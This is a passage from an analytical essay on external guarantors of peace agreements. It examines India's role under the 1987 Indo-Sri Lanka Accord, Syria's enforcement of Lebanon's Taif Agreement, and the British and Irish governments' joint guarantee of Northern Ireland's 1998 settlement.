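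India wanted neither an independent Tamil state nor a Sri Lankan military victory. *Major Lessons from Operation Pawan for Future Regional Stability Operations* (Kalyanaraman, 2012) explains that India feared the military ties Sri Lanka was forming with Pakistan, China and Western countries. India also had a large Tamil population in the state of Tamil Nadu, which had taken in about 150,000 refugees by the end of 1987. Indian officials worried that separatism would grow there if India abandoned Sri Lanka's Tamils or if those Tamils won their own state.

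India therefore mediated between the two sides while arming and training the Tamil groups. The aid gave India some control over the militants and was meant to convince the Sri Lankan government that it could not win by force. In 1985 an Indian minister promised leaders of five armed groups that India would ensure that a settlement was honestly implemented, according to an extract from an Indian judicial inquiry posted by Tamil Nation.

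Rajiv Gandhi, who became India's prime minister in 1984, cut back the aid. In May 1987 the Sri Lankan army began an offensive in the Jaffna peninsula, the Tigers' northern stronghold. India sent food by sea, but the Sri Lankan navy turned the boats back. On 4 June Indian transport planes, escorted by fighter jets, dropped food over Jaffna. India had signalled that it would not allow a military solution, and Sri Lanka scaled down its attack.

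Both sides had already asked for an Indian guarantee. President J. R. Jayewardene's government said in February 1987 that it expected India to guarantee any agreement, and the Tigers wanted India to sign as guarantor of Tamil interests. Kalyanaraman thinks each hoped to use India's power against the other.

### What India guaranteed

Gandhi and Jayewardene signed the Indo-Sri Lanka Accord in Colombo on 29 July 1987. Under the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, *Indo-Lanka Accord* (1987), Sri Lanka would set up elected provincial councils and temporarily merge the north and east into one province with a single council. The east also had many Muslims and Sinhalese, so its voters would decide in a referendum by the end of 1988 whether to stay in the merged province, though Jayewardene could postpone the vote. Tamil and English would become official languages alongside Sinhala.

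A ceasefire was to begin within 48 hours. Within 72 hours of the ceasefire, the militants would hand in their weapons and the army would return to the camps it had occupied before its May offensive. The provincial elections were not due until the end of December. The Tigers would disarm months before any Tamil government took office, with only India's promise to protect them in the meantime.

India undertook to "underwrite and guarantee the resolutions" in the Accord. If the militants refused the terms, India would stop them from using its territory, help the Sri Lankan navy against them, and give the government military assistance on request. The Accord did not say what India would do if the government failed to hand over power. An annexure allowed Jayewardene to invite Indian peacekeepers to enforce the ceasefire, but gave India no right to send them without an invitation. Their deployment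 therefore depended on the consent of the government, one of the parties India was supposed to hold to the agreement. The guarantors of Cyprus, by contrast, had a treaty right to act, though its scope was unclear.

Gandhi and Jayewardene also exchanged letters, which appear in SATP's *Indo-Sri Lanka Agreement to Establish Peace and Normalcy in Sri Lanka* (1987). Sri Lanka agreed not to let other countries use Trincomalee or any other port for military purposes that harmed India's interests. It would also discuss with India its use of foreign military and intelligence personnel, and review its agreements with foreign broadcasters. In return, India, the Tigers' former patron, would deport Sri Lankans who advocated separatism and provide training and military supplies to Sri Lanka's forces.

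Indian officials also made private promises to both sides, and keeping either set of promises required Indian troops. They promised the Tigers a dominant role in an interim government, a regional Tamil police service, and monthly payments to replace the taxes the Tigers collected in Jaffna. They promised Jayewardene that India would protect him and his government if opponents tried to overthrow him.

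### The party that did not sign

No Tamil group signed the Accord. Gandhi's officials brought Prabhakaran to New Delhi and showed him a draft, which he refused to endorse. He objected especially to the merger being temporary and to the referendum. He gave way under pressure. After returning to Jaffna, he told his followers that "a great power has decided to determine our political fate".

P. V. Narasimha Rao, a senior Indian minister, had advised against rushing. He suggested that Sri Lanka's government and the militants should ideally sign the agreement themselves, and that India should first find out whether either wanted a lasting settlement. J. N. Dixit, India's envoy in Colombo, was reporting that Jayewardene and his advisers still seemed to be stalling. The outgoing head of India's foreign intelligence agency and the head of its domestic one doubted that the Tigers would keep to the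 agreement. The incoming head of the foreign agency thought they would if they got an important role in running the merged province.

Asked what would happen if the Tigers fought, the army chief, General Krishnaswamy Sundarji, replied that Indian forces could neutralise them within two weeks. A. S. Kalkat, who later commanded the Indian force, gives a similar account in *Indias Lanka Odyssey* (Kalkat 2022).

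### From collecting weapons to the assault on Jaffna

The first troops of the Indian Peace Keeping Force landed near Jaffna on 30 July. The initial deployment was about 10,000 soldiers, enough for a strong guarantee by Walter's measure. Jayewardene wanted them there partly so he could move his own army south, where the Janatha Vimukthi Peramuna (JVP), a Sinhalese Marxist party, was leading a revolt. The Tigers wanted Indian soldiers to supervise the ceasefire because they would not accept Sri Lankan ones.

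The force's first commander was told simply to "implement the Accord", which he took to mean separating the two armies and collecting the militants' weapons. The Tigers handed over some older arms but kept others, and continued to attack rival Tamil groups. The Indians then took responsibility for law and order in the north and east. In September a Tiger officer named Thileepan died in Jaffna after a hunger strike against India, and his death turned many Tamils against the force.

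In early October the Sri Lankan navy captured a group of Tigers, including two area commanders. Members of the group killed themselves in custody. The Tigers blamed India for not securing the captives' release and massacred Sinhalese civilians in retaliation. The Indian government decided to use force to make the Tigers comply with the Accord, and the Tigers launched their first direct attack on Indian troops.

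The Indian army was not ready to fight the Tigers. Its planners had prepared instead for a coup in Colombo or a foreign intervention. Kalyanaraman writes that taking Jaffna required at least seven or eight brigades, but the force had two in the sector. Most of its fighting units were at little more than half strength, and the Tigers had better weapons for close combat. Acting on false information that Prabhakaran was near Jaffna's university, commandos landed by helicopter on a football ground and came under heavy fire.

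Reinforcements eventually took the city, but the Tigers escaped into the jungles to the south. The army now had to govern Jaffna as well as fight a guerrilla war. It reopened schools, arranged food supplies and helped refugees return. At its peak the force had between 80,000 and 100,000 troops, depending on the count.

Even then, the Indian army's orders remained confused. Headquarters told units at different times to "weaken", "isolate" or "marginalize" the Tigers. The defence minister told parliament in November 1987 that India had no desire to hurt them, but the following year the army launched an operation to capture their leaders dead or alive. India hoped that fighting the Tigers would bring them back into the settlement, so it had reason not to destroy them. Prabhakaran therefore had little reason to believe that he would lose everything by refusing the Accord.

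### The dead and the abuses

By 17 July 1988, 511 Indian soldiers had been killed and 1,526 injured, according to a ministerial answer in Rajya Sabha's *IPKF Personnel killed Injured in Sri Lanka* (1988). India's official total for the whole deployment is 1,165 dead and 3,009 wounded, though Kalkat puts the wounded at almost 7,000. The Tigers' losses are uncertain, but one estimate is more than 5,000 killed and wounded.

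Civilian deaths are harder still to count. *Naming Sri Lanka's Dead and Disappeared* (ITJP and HRDAG, 2026), released by two human rights groups, names 10,427 people killed or missing between October 1987 and March 1990, according to The Morning Telegraph. The list covers several communities and is not a count of people killed by Indian soldiers. The Tamil diaspora group Ilankai Tamil Sangam (2007) says that over 7,000 Tamil civilians died, but does not show how it reached that figure.

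Amnesty International's *Sri Lanka* gives more specific evidence of abuses by Indian troops. It documents 43 disappearances, mostly in the Jaffna district during and just after the October 1987 offensive. It also describes accusations of torture and unlawful killings, and says the force held thousands of prisoners outside both Sri Lankan and Indian law. Several dozen Tamil women testified on oath that Indian soldiers had raped them.

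In October 1987 Indian soldiers fought Tigers inside Jaffna's main hospital. According to human rights reports summarised in *Allegations of abuses committed by the IPKF in Sri Lanka*, the Tigers used civilians there as shields, and the Indians fired indiscriminately and later killed some of the wounded. In August 1989 Indian troops killed at least 66 civilians at Valvettithurai, on the Jaffna peninsula, according to JURIST's *Sri Lanka Tamil victims of India's 1989 Valvettithurai massacre seek $15 million* (2025). By then, the soldiers who had come to protect Tamils had become the main danger for many of them. Residents and a human rights group have since filed a compensation claim over the killings with Sri Lanka's reparations office.

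### Both sides want India out

India pressed on with the political part of the settlement. In November 1988, the merged province elected a council in a vote that the Tigers boycotted. The Eelam People's Revolutionary Liberation Front, a rival Tamil group allied with India, took control of the council, and its leader Varatharaja Perumal became chief minister. His government relied on Indian troops for protection, and Colombo gave it little real power.

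Ranasinghe Premadasa, who had opposed the Accord as prime minister, succeeded Jayewardene as president in January 1989. The JVP was using the Indian presence to rally Sinhalese nationalists against the government. At the panel described in Brookings India's *Revisiting Interventionism* (2019), a former Indian envoy recalled that Premadasa believed he could negotiate more easily with both the JVP and the Tigers once the Indians had gone.

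The Tigers had their own reason to talk, since the Indians were the stronger of their two enemies. They opened negotiations with Premadasa's government in the spring of 1989, and in June Premadasa publicly demanded that India withdraw its troops by the end of July. Several later accounts say that his government also gave the Tigers weapons to use against the Indians, who were fighting them at Sri Lanka's invitation, and against India's Tamil allies.

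Gandhi resisted the deadline, arguing that India still had to protect the Tamils and see power devolved. But India had justified its military role by Sri Lanka's invitation, which Premadasa had withdrawn. In September the two governments agreed on a timetable for Indian troops to leave. Gandhi lost an election that autumn, and his successor, V. P. Singh, completed the withdrawal on 24 March 1990.

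As the Indians pulled back, the Tigers overran the militia that India had helped build for the provincial government. On 1 March Perumal's council passed a resolution declaring an independent Eelam, and he soon fled to India. The Tigers took over much of the north and east, and by June they were at war with Premadasa's government again. Indian troops did not return. In January 1991 India's foreign minister promised never to send troops into the conflict again, according to a chronology archived by UNHCR.

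On 21 May 1991 a Tiger suicide bomber killed Rajiv Gandhi at an election rally in Tamil Nadu. Another Tiger assassin killed Premadasa two years later. The civil war lasted until 2009, when the Sri Lankan army destroyed the Tigers and killed Prabhakaran.

### Which flaw mattered most?

Indian military writers have focused on poor planning. Kalyanaraman writes that intelligence agencies did not share what they knew and that the Tamil Nadu government withheld information about the Tigers. At the Brookings panel, Kalkat recalled that his soldiers arrived with weapons meant for the desert border with Pakistan, and he had the barrels cut down because they caught in the branches. Better preparation would have saved lives in Jaffna, but planning was probably not the decisive flaw, because the force later grew to several times its original size and still could not make the Tigers accept the Accord.

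In *The IPKF in Sri Lanka*, Mehra (2025), a retired general, argues that the army stabilised Jaffna and made elections possible, and that wavering politicians then wasted its success. The contradictory orders partly support this view. However, the government those elections produced collapsed as soon as the troops left, which suggests that the army had suppressed the opposition to the settlement without reducing it.

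India's strategic aims did more political damage. Gandhi said that the letters had "seen to the security problems in our region" (quoted in Colombo Telegraph). India could get what it wanted on ports and foreign advisers even if the Tamils never got a working council. The letters also helped Sinhalese nationalists portray devolution as a foreign demand. Yet these aims gave India the self-interest that Walter considers necessary in a guarantor, and they help explain why it accepted heavy losses. The Tigers objected mainly because the Accord ruled out an independent state, and they would have done so even if India had asked for nothing in return.

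The Sri Lankan government's reluctance was more serious. Jayewardene signed the accord a few weeks after Indian aircraft had entered Sri Lankan airspace without permission, and much of his cabinet opposed it. His successor, Premadasa, ended the guarantee by asking India to withdraw its troops. But Jayewardene's government was still cooperating with India when India's war with the Tigers began in October 1987. Without that war, Premadasa would have had less to offer the Tigers and less reason to demand that India leave.

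The Tigers' absence from the accord therefore seems to have mattered most. India met Walter's conditions better than most guarantors, with a strong interest, a large army and thousands of soldiers at risk. But the Tigers wanted a separate state, and a guarantee could not make a provincial council worth more to them. If sharing power in the Red and Blue example were worth only 2 to Red instead of 5, the chance of punishment needed to deter a seizure would rise from 1 in 2 to 7 in 8. If sharing were worth less than the 1 that Red gets from a punished seizure, even certain punishment would not deter a seizure.

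Asking Prabhakaran to sign the accord, as Rao suggested, might have shown India how little of it he accepted before it sent troops to disarm him, though signing would not have changed his aims. The best argument against this view is that the Tigers might have settled for control of the merged province, as the incoming intelligence chief believed. India did offer them a leading role in the interim government. They kept weapons back anyway, perhaps because they did not trust Jayewardene to honour the arrangement, and perhaps because they had never given up on independence. Either motive would have led them to act in much the same way in the autumn of 1987.

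### What survives of the Accord

Sri Lanka's parliament passed the 13th Amendment in November 1987 to create the provincial councils. The amendment remains in force and applies to all nine provinces, although the councils were a response to Tamil demands in two of them. The promised referendum in the east never took place. The Supreme Court ended the merger of the north and east in 2006, ruling that the president had lacked the power to merge them.

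The provincial councils currently have no elected members. A former minister complained in The Federal's *Sri Lanka* that successive governments have postponed provincial elections for almost a decade and governed through appointed governors. The JVP, which once took up arms against the Accord, now leads the ruling coalition. It promised in 2024 to hold the elections within a year of forming a government, but The Federal reports that it became more reluctant after losing some 1.8 million votes in the 2025 local elections.

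India still calls for full implementation of the Thirteenth Amendment, including at the UN Human Rights Council (Sakshi Post, *Sri Lanka should implement 13th Amendment to Constitution for better future*), but no longer offers to enforce it. In May 2026 a Sri Lankan minister said that provincial council elections would definitely take place that year (Ada Derana, *Provincial Council elections will be held within this year*, 2026). By November the government had told the Elections Commission that it planned to hold them in four of the nine provinces in mid-2027 (Lanka Newspapers, *Sri Lanka Plans Provincial Council Elections for Mid-2027*, 2026). The parliamentary committee due to recommend an electoral system had still not reported.

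## Syria in Lebanon, 1989–2005: a guarantor that became the ruler

The Taif Agreement of 1989 set the terms for ending Lebanon's civil war, and Syria enforced them. Unlike India, which had failed to subdue the Tamil Tigers, Syria defeated the main armed opponent of Taif within a year, and the war between Lebanon's militias stopped. Syrian troops then stayed until April 2005, and for most of that time the Syrian government ultimately decided who ran Lebanon.

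### What Taif promised

In September 1988 Lebanon's outgoing president, Amin Gemayel, appointed General Michel Aoun as prime minister. Custom reserved the post for a Sunni and Aoun was a Maronite, so a rival government under Selim Hoss, a Sunni, stayed in office in West Beirut. In March 1989 Aoun declared a "war of liberation" against the Syrian troops in Lebanon, as Arab News' *Taif's peace pact for Lebanon* recounts. That October Saudi Arabia brought surviving members of the parliament elected in 1972 to the city of Taif, where 58 of them approved a new settlement.

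*The Taif Agreement* (1989) called for equal numbers of Christian and Muslim seats in parliament, replacing the old ratio of six to five. It also moved much of the Maronite president's power to the cabinet. He could attend cabinet meetings but not vote, and the cabinet could insist on a decision he sent back. Major decisions, such as the budget, treaties and election laws, needed two-thirds of the ministers, and the cabinet would fall if more than a third of them left. Any bloc with more than a third of the posts could therefore block major decisions or bring down the government.

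The Taif Agreement called the abolition of political sectarianism a "fundamental national objective" but set no date for it. Rosiny (2015) points out in *A Quarter Century of Transitory Power-Sharing* that Taif instead took communal quotas that had rested on a verbal agreement and wrote them into the constitution.

All militias were to hand their weapons to the state within six months. Syrian forces would help the government extend its authority for at most two years, starting once Lebanon had ratified the agreement, elected a president, formed a cabinet and amended the constitution. The two governments would then decide to move the Syrian troops back to the Bekaa valley in the east and agree on how many could stay there and for how long.

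The Taif Agreement set no date for Syria to leave Lebanon altogether. It left the matter to a joint decision by the two governments, which offered little protection if Syria came to control the Lebanese one. A committee of three Arab states, including Saudi Arabia, offered to help with the arrangements, but only if both governments wanted it to. No outsider had a duty under Taif to monitor Syria, whereas in the nineteenth century several powers had monitored the Ottomans and one another on Mount Lebanon.

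### Why the United States and Saudi Arabia accepted Syria

Syria first sent its army into Lebanon in 1976, when Christian leaders facing defeat by the PLO and its Lebanese allies asked for help. The scholar Michael Kerr, writing for the peacebuilding charity Conciliation Resources, says the United States brokered an informal understanding that Israel would not respond with force. Henry Kissinger hoped to draw Syria away from the Soviet Union. He failed, but in Kerr's view the Americans had set a precedent for accepting a Syrian solution in Lebanon.

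By 1989 there was no obvious alternative to Syria as guarantor. Saudi Arabia could bring the Lebanese deputies together, but it had no army in Lebanon to make the militias obey them. The Western force of the 1980s had left after its losses, and the countries that sent it did not want to return. Syria already had tens of thousands of soldiers in Lebanon.

Canopy Forum's *The Unmelting Lebanese National Pot* links Lebanon's long peace to the coalition that the United States, Saudi Arabia, Syria and others formed against Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The coalition helps explain why the Americans, who wanted Syria in it, let Syria use its role in Lebanon so freely that autumn. Aoun had also received weapons from Iraq. But the coalition cannot explain why the Saudis had accepted Syria's role ten months before the invasion.

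### The defeat of General Aoun

Aoun rejected Taif largely because it did not require Syria to leave. He commanded about 20,000 of the Lebanese army's 42,000 soldiers, according to *Taif Accord*, from the University of Notre Dame's Peace Accords Matrix. Parliament elected René Moawad president on 5 November 1989, and assassins killed him seventeen days later. His successor, Elias Hrawi, also had Syrian support.

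On 13 October 1990, Syrian forces and Lebanese army units loyal to Hrawi defeated Aoun, who took refuge in the French embassy. Peace Accords Matrix's *Withdrawal of Troops* cites a Washington Post report from that week in which Lebanese officials said the United States had agreed not to block the attack.

An article published by the Middle East Forum argues that the war ended with another act of war, not with a settlement that most Lebanese accepted. The argument has some merit, since the deputies who approved Taif had been elected seventeen years earlier. But using force against an armed group that rejects a settlement is part of a guarantor's job. Syria's later conduct is harder to defend, because Syria enforced only the terms that suited it.

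### From enforcing the settlement to running the country

Lebanon's parliament ordered all militias to dissolve by 30 April 1991. The Christian Lebanese Forces, the Shiite Amal and the main Druze militia gave the government lists of more than 36,000 members they wanted it to employ. The government offered to hire 16,000, half of them Christian and half Muslim. Parliament also passed an amnesty for crimes committed during the war.

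Hezbollah, a Shiite militia backed by Iran, kept its weapons, although the Taif Agreement made no exception for it. Joseph Bahout, a political scientist, explains in *Reconciliation, reform and resilience* (Picard and Ramsbotham 2012) that Hezbollah could remain armed as long as its actions fitted Syria's strategy towards Israel. Western governments accepted this partly because they wanted to keep Syria in peace talks. Hezbollah's defenders said it was resisting the Israeli occupation of southern Lebanon, where an Israeli-backed militia had also refused to disband. That was a serious argument until Israel withdrew in May 2000, but Hezbollah kept its weapons afterwards. The groups that had disarmed had only Syria to protect them against Hezbollah.

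In May 1991 Syria and Lebanon agreed on a treaty to coordinate defence and foreign policy, and a separate defence and security pact followed in September. According to Peace Accords Matrix, the May treaty strengthened Syria's presence in Lebanon.

Lebanon held its first elections since 1972 in August and September 1992, before Syrian forces had redeployed and despite strong Christian opposition. Many Christians boycotted them, and Peace Accords Matrix reports violence and fraud. Taif had called for large electoral districts, but the government divided Mount Lebanon into smaller ones and raised the number of seats to 128 instead of the agreed 108. Two of the new seats went to the small Alawite community, which had previously had none. Syria's president, Hafez al-Assad, was also an Alawite. Christians and Muslims still had 64 seats each, as the principle of parity required, but this did not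 help Christian voters much if Syria could influence which Christians won.

The Taif Agreement's deadline for Syrian troops to redeploy passed in September 1992, two years after Lebanon amended its constitution, but the troops stayed where they were. Syria's supporters argued that Lebanon had not finished the political reforms and that Israel still occupied the south. Lebanon's government did not insist on the deadline, and the agreement's foreign sponsors did not enforce it.

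Syria rarely needed its soldiers to get its way, because the Taif Agreement had divided power among a president, a prime minister and a speaker of parliament who often disagreed. Each needed Syria's support against the other two. Bahout calls Syria Taif's "first and ultimate regulator". The researcher Karam Karam, also writing in Picard and Ramsbotham's collection, says the three men bargained personally "under the supervision of Damascus".

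Lebanon's constitution barred presidents from serving consecutive six-year terms. In 1995 parliament amended it, with Syrian backing, to give Hrawi three more years. Syria also favoured his successor, the army commander Émile Lahoud, whose term parliament extended by three years in September 2004. Both men were Maronites, so the Maronites kept the presidency, which custom assigned to them, but Syria had largely decided who would hold it.

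### How Syria lost its hold

In Sri Lanka, President Premadasa had ended India's guarantee by withdrawing the invitation to its troops. A Lebanese president who owed his office to Syria could hardly do the same. The pressure on Syria to leave came instead from the foreign governments that had accepted its role and from Lebanese outside the government.

American interests changed after the attacks of September 2001. As Bahout recounts, the United States wanted Syria to disarm Hezbollah and give up its ties with the Palestinian group Hamas, and after the 2003 invasion it had an army in neighboring Iraq. Syria refused to do either. On 2 September 2004 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1559, sponsored by the United States and France, which called for foreign forces to leave Lebanon, for all militias to disarm, and for a free and fair presidential election. Parliament extended Lahoud's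 term the next day.

Rafik Hariri, the Sunni businessman who had been prime minister for most of the years since 1992, opposed the extension in private but voted for it under Syrian pressure. He resigned that October. On 14 February 2005 a bomb in Beirut killed him and 21 other people. Many Lebanese blamed Syria. In 2020 a UN-backed tribunal convicted a member of Hezbollah in his absence, but said it had no direct evidence of Syrian involvement.

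Hezbollah and its allies held a mass rally on 8 March to thank Syria. On 14 March an even larger crowd demanded that Syrian troops leave. Samir Frangieh, a politician on the anti-Syrian side, recalled in an interview in Picard and Ramsbotham's collection that the turnout was far larger than the protest's leaders had expected. The last Syrian troops left on 26 April (*External Intervention and the Struggle over Post-Syria Lebanon*).

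The protests and the foreign pressure probably made each other more effective. Lebanese crowds undermined Syria's claim that Lebanon wanted its troops, and Syria could not easily suppress the protests while the United States and France were looking for a reason to punish it.

### Could Taif stand without Syria?

Two coalitions took their names from the dates of the two rallies. Hariri's son Saad led the 14 March coalition, which had American and Saudi support. Hezbollah led the 8 March coalition with the support of Syria and Iran. Aoun, who had returned from exile, sided with Hezbollah.

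Karam argues that Lebanon's politicians no longer had an arbiter for their disputes. Shiite ministers resigned from the cabinet in 2006, and Lahoud's departure in November 2007 left the presidency vacant for six months. In May 2008 the government tried to shut down Hezbollah's private telephone network, and Hezbollah and its allies seized West Beirut. The army did not intervene. Bahout thinks it would probably have split if it had, with units joining different factions.

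On 21 May the rivals reached a deal in Doha, Qatar's capital, with help from Qatar, the Arab League and other governments, including Syria's. They agreed that the army commander, Michel Suleiman, would become president, and promised not to use weapons for political gain. The opposition received 11 of the 30 cabinet posts, more than a third, which allowed it to block major decisions and bring down the cabinet. Like a larger share for Red in the earlier example, the concession risked inviting further demands. In January 2011 the resignation of 11 ministers brought down Saad Hariri's government.

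Taif survived in 2008, but only after outsiders had helped to renegotiate how the cabinet worked. The fighting lasted days instead of years, and the rivals returned to a government with equal numbers of Christians and Muslims. The settlement was partly self-enforcing because the rivals remembered the civil war and none could expect to rule the whole country alone. But this did not stop the best-armed party, which Syria had spared from disarmament, from using force to improve its share, so Syria's favouritism continued to shape Lebanon's politics after its army had left.

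Karam warns against blaming Syria for everything. Lebanese leaders went on handing out public jobs and contracts to their own followers after 2005, and most of the reforms Taif had promised still did not happen.

### Peace at the price of democracy

Walter's 1997 article cites Syria in Lebanon as an example of a credible guarantor, since Syria already had enough troops in the country to punish any side. However, the agreement she counts as a success is the 1976 Riyadh agreement, not Taif. That success is doubtful, since the war continued, and by 1978 Syrian troops were fighting Christian militias in Beirut.

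Taif is a better example for her theory, because after 1990 Syria did prevent a return to civil war. But a guarantee that stops a war may not protect the terms on which the parties agreed to stop fighting. A guarantor can take more for itself as punishment becomes more certain. In the Red and Blue example, if the chance of punishment is even, seizing power is worth the same to Red as sharing it, so Red would revolt if the guarantor took any of its share. If punishment is certain, seizing power is worth only 1 to Red and sharing it is worth 5, so the guarantor can take almost 4 of Red's 5 and Red will still keep the peace.

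Marie-Joëlle Zahar, a political scientist at the Université de Montréal, argued in a 2005 chapter that foreign protectors had repeatedly brought Lebanon peace to the detriment of democracy. In a later article for Conciliation Resources, she explained why the Lebanese keep turning to them. A weak state cannot stop one group from using violence or assure the others that they will be safe if they obey the rules, so groups that feel threatened arm themselves or look for a foreign ally. But a protector that benefits from being needed has little reason to help build a state that could replace it.

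The years of Syrian control largely support her view. The government forced private broadcasters to stop carrying news in 1994 and restricted them further by law in 1996. *External Intervention and the Failure of the Lebanese to Build the Strong State* concludes that Syria kept Lebanon's groups from returning to war but did not help build the state. The Peace Accords Matrix scores Taif's implementation at about 59 out of 100 after ten years, though it credits Lebanon with rebuilding its army, which had about 50,000 soldiers by 1994. Bahout notes, however, that the army had to coordinate closely with Syria's military and intelligence services.

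Defenders of Syria's role reply that only a dominant power could have ended the war. Their best evidence is that, according to Kerr, Lebanese leaders had already negotiated most of Taif's political terms in 1976, including equal seats in parliament and a weaker president. Those terms did not end the war, and neither did peace conferences in 1984 or a pact among three militias in 1985. Lebanon seems to have needed someone able to impose a compromise more than it needed new terms. Even Syria could not impose one until the Americans stood aside in 1990.

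This is a good defence of what Syria did in 1990 and 1991, but a much weaker one of what it did later. Walter advises guarantors to stay until a country has a new government and a new national army, and Lebanon had both by the mid-1990s. Nobody can know whether war would have returned if Syria had pulled back in 1992, but it is hard to see how extending Hrawi's presidency by three years, and later Lahoud's, helped prevent it.

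## Northern Ireland since 1998: two governments as joint guarantors

Northern Ireland's 1998 settlement has two guarantors, the British and Irish governments, which signed a treaty with each other to support it. Syria, by contrast, had no partner in Lebanon that could hold it to Taif's terms. Northern Ireland's power-sharing government first took office in December 1999 and has not functioned for nearly ten of the 27 years since, but the war that the settlement was meant to end has not resumed.

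Northern Ireland stayed in the United Kingdom when the rest of the island became independent in 1922. Unionists, mostly Protestants, want to remain in the UK, and nationalists, mostly Catholics, want a united Ireland. Unionists governed alone until 1972, when Britain imposed direct rule from London. More than 3,500 people died in the Troubles, a conflict from the late 1960s to 1998 involving the Irish Republican Army (IRA), loyalist (militant unionist) groups and British forces. The first power-sharing government collapsed in May 1974 after five months, during a strike by unionist workers.

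### What the governments promised

The parties reached the Good Friday Agreement on 10 April 1998, in talks chaired by George Mitchell, a former US senator. In referendums that May, 71 percent of voters approved it in Northern Ireland and 94 percent in the Republic. The Democratic Unionist Party (DUP), led by Ian Paisley, opposed it.

*The Agreement* provides for a 108-member Assembly at Stormont, in Belfast. Parties receive ministries in proportion to their seats. Key decisions need support from both unionist and nationalist members, and any 30 members can demand such a vote on other matters. A First Minister and a deputy First Minister lead the government jointly, and if one leaves office, the other loses office too. Either minister's party can therefore bring down the government by withdrawing from office.

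The two governments signed their treaty the same day. It has only four articles (Government of Ireland, 2000). Under the first, Northern Ireland will remain in the UK unless a majority of its people choose otherwise. If majorities north and south want a united Ireland, both governments have a "binding obligation" to legislate for it. Whichever state is sovereign must govern with "rigorous impartiality". In the second, the governments affirm their "solemn commitment to support, and where appropriate implement" the parties' agreement.

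None of the four articles uses the word "guarantee" or specifies what one government may do if the other breaks its commitments. They also don't give either government the right to intervene by force that Article IV arguably gave the guarantors in Cyprus.

Ireland amended its constitution to give up its territorial claim to Northern Ireland. This assured unionists that Dublin would not seek unity without the region's consent, while Britain promised nationalists not to block unity if a majority voted for it. However, a British minister decides whether a majority looks likely enough to require a vote.

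The Agreement made it hard for a party to keep only the institutions it liked. Unionists mainly wanted the Assembly, while nationalists cared more about a council where Northern Ireland's ministers meet Irish ministers. According to the text, neither body can function successfully without the other.

An independent commission under a Canadian general, John de Chastelain, was to verify disarmament. The parties promised to use "any influence they may have" to get paramilitary groups to disarm within two years. The IRA had not signed the Agreement, and this wording let its political ally, Sinn Féin, say that it had promised only to try. The governments had more control over the early release of prisoners, which they would grant only to members of groups that kept a ceasefire.

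### An unequal partnership

*The Agreement* says that the British Parliament's power to legislate for Northern Ireland "would remain unaffected". Ireland's main channel of influence is the British-Irish Intergovernmental Conference, where ministers from both governments meet. Ireland may put forward "views and proposals" there on matters that Britain has not handed over to the Assembly. Decisions require both governments' agreement, and neither gives up sovereignty. If Britain rejects an Irish proposal, Ireland can protest, seek other governments' support or look for a court with jurisdiction.

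Britain was also hardly an outsider, since its soldiers had fought the IRA and unionists looked to it as their kin state. Ireland fits the usual description of a guarantor better, but it had much less power to enforce the settlement.

The essay *1998 agreement* argues that the Agreement is best understood as a foundational constitutional document, and that this reading was always likely to clash with a purely internal British view of the law, under which Parliament can change what it enacted. But a change that is valid in a British court can still breach Britain's treaty with Ireland.

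### Britain suspends the government

The clash came within weeks. The Ulster Unionist leader, David Trimble, had entered government with Sinn Féin before the IRA gave up any weapons, and he threatened to resign if it did not start disarming. In February 2000 the British government passed a law allowing it to suspend the institutions, and it suspended them on 11 February. It wanted to keep Trimble from resigning, which might have ended both his career and the power-sharing government.

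The Irish government objected that the Agreement gave Britain no power to suspend the institutions by itself. Britain could point to Parliament's unaffected power to legislate, but Ireland had the better argument under the treaty because Britain had promised to support the institutions, and the text provided for a review if difficulties arose but did not mention suspension. Britain suspended the institutions anyway, and the IRA broke off contact with de Chastelain's commission.

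The governments then worked together. In May they extended the disarmament deadline by a year, and the IRA agreed to let two statesmen, Martti Ahtisaari of Finland and Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa, inspect some of its arms dumps. Britain restored the Assembly on 30 May. In 2001 Britain suspended the Assembly twice more, for a day each time, to give the parties more weeks to elect first ministers. The IRA destroyed its first weapons that October.

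In October 2002 police raided Sinn Féin's offices at Stormont over an alleged IRA spy ring, and unionists prepared to walk out. Britain suspended the institutions again, this time for more than four and a half years. Direct rule kept public services running but also let the parties avoid governing together. In elections held during the suspension, the DUP and Sinn Féin overtook their more moderate rivals.

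### Verifying disarmament

In 2003 the two governments agreed to create an Independent Monitoring Commission, which reported on paramilitary activity from 2004 to 2011. Its four members came from Northern Ireland, Britain, Ireland and the United States. It could recommend penalties for parties linked to armed groups, and Britain withheld public money from Sinn Féin after one of the commission's reports. Sinn Féin complained that the Agreement did not provide for such a body.

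In December 2004 robbers stole £26.5 million from a Belfast bank, and the British and Irish governments blamed the IRA. The following month IRA members killed a Catholic man, Robert McCartney, after an argument in a bar. Irish ministers condemned Sinn Féin, and the White House invited McCartney's sisters to its St Patrick's Day celebration instead of Sinn Féin's leader. Pressure from Dublin and Washington was harder for Sinn Féin to dismiss as British hostility than pressure from London.

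The IRA ended its armed campaign in July 2005. On 26 September de Chastelain's commission reported that the IRA had put all its weapons beyond use, more than five years after the original deadline. The commissioners had watched the work and compared what they saw with British and Irish security estimates. A Catholic priest and a Methodist minister also witnessed it. The commission published no photographs or inventory, and Paisley refused to accept its word.

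As Walter's theory would predict, the IRA did not disarm fully until Sinn Féin had sat in government and become the largest nationalist party. But the weapons it kept as insurance gave unionists a reason to leave that government, which nearly destroyed the settlement. The commissions could not make anyone disarm, but they gave unionist leaders evidence from a source other than the IRA or the British government, and over several years that evidence made sharing power easier to defend.

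### The threat behind St Andrews

In October 2006 the governments brought the parties to St Andrews, in Scotland, and proposed that Sinn Féin support the police and courts and that the DUP share power with Sinn Féin. Once the Assembly returned, Britain would repeal the suspension law, to which Ireland had long objected.

The governments had also told the parties that if they failed, Britain would close the Assembly and stop paying its members, and London and Dublin would run more policies jointly. The DUP considered a larger Irish role worse than ordinary direct rule.

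No local party could seize Northern Ireland's government while Britain was sovereign, but a party could refuse to take part. Suppose a unionist party values sharing power at 5 and direct rule from London at 6, so it stays out. If staying out instead gives the Irish government a larger role, which the party values at only 4, it will return to sharing power. The same threat would not have persuaded Sinn Féin, which wanted a larger Irish role, so the two governments needed to put different pressure on each party.

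Sinn Féin voted to support the police in January 2007. Paisley missed the March deadline but agreed to take office in May, and the governments accepted the delay. On 8 May he became First Minister, with Martin McGuinness, a former IRA commander, as his deputy. Power-sharing then continued without a break for almost ten years. The St Andrews Agreement is probably the two guarantors' greatest success, though the IRA's disarmament and the DUP's election victories had made it easier for Paisley to agree.

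### Brexit puts the guarantors on opposite sides

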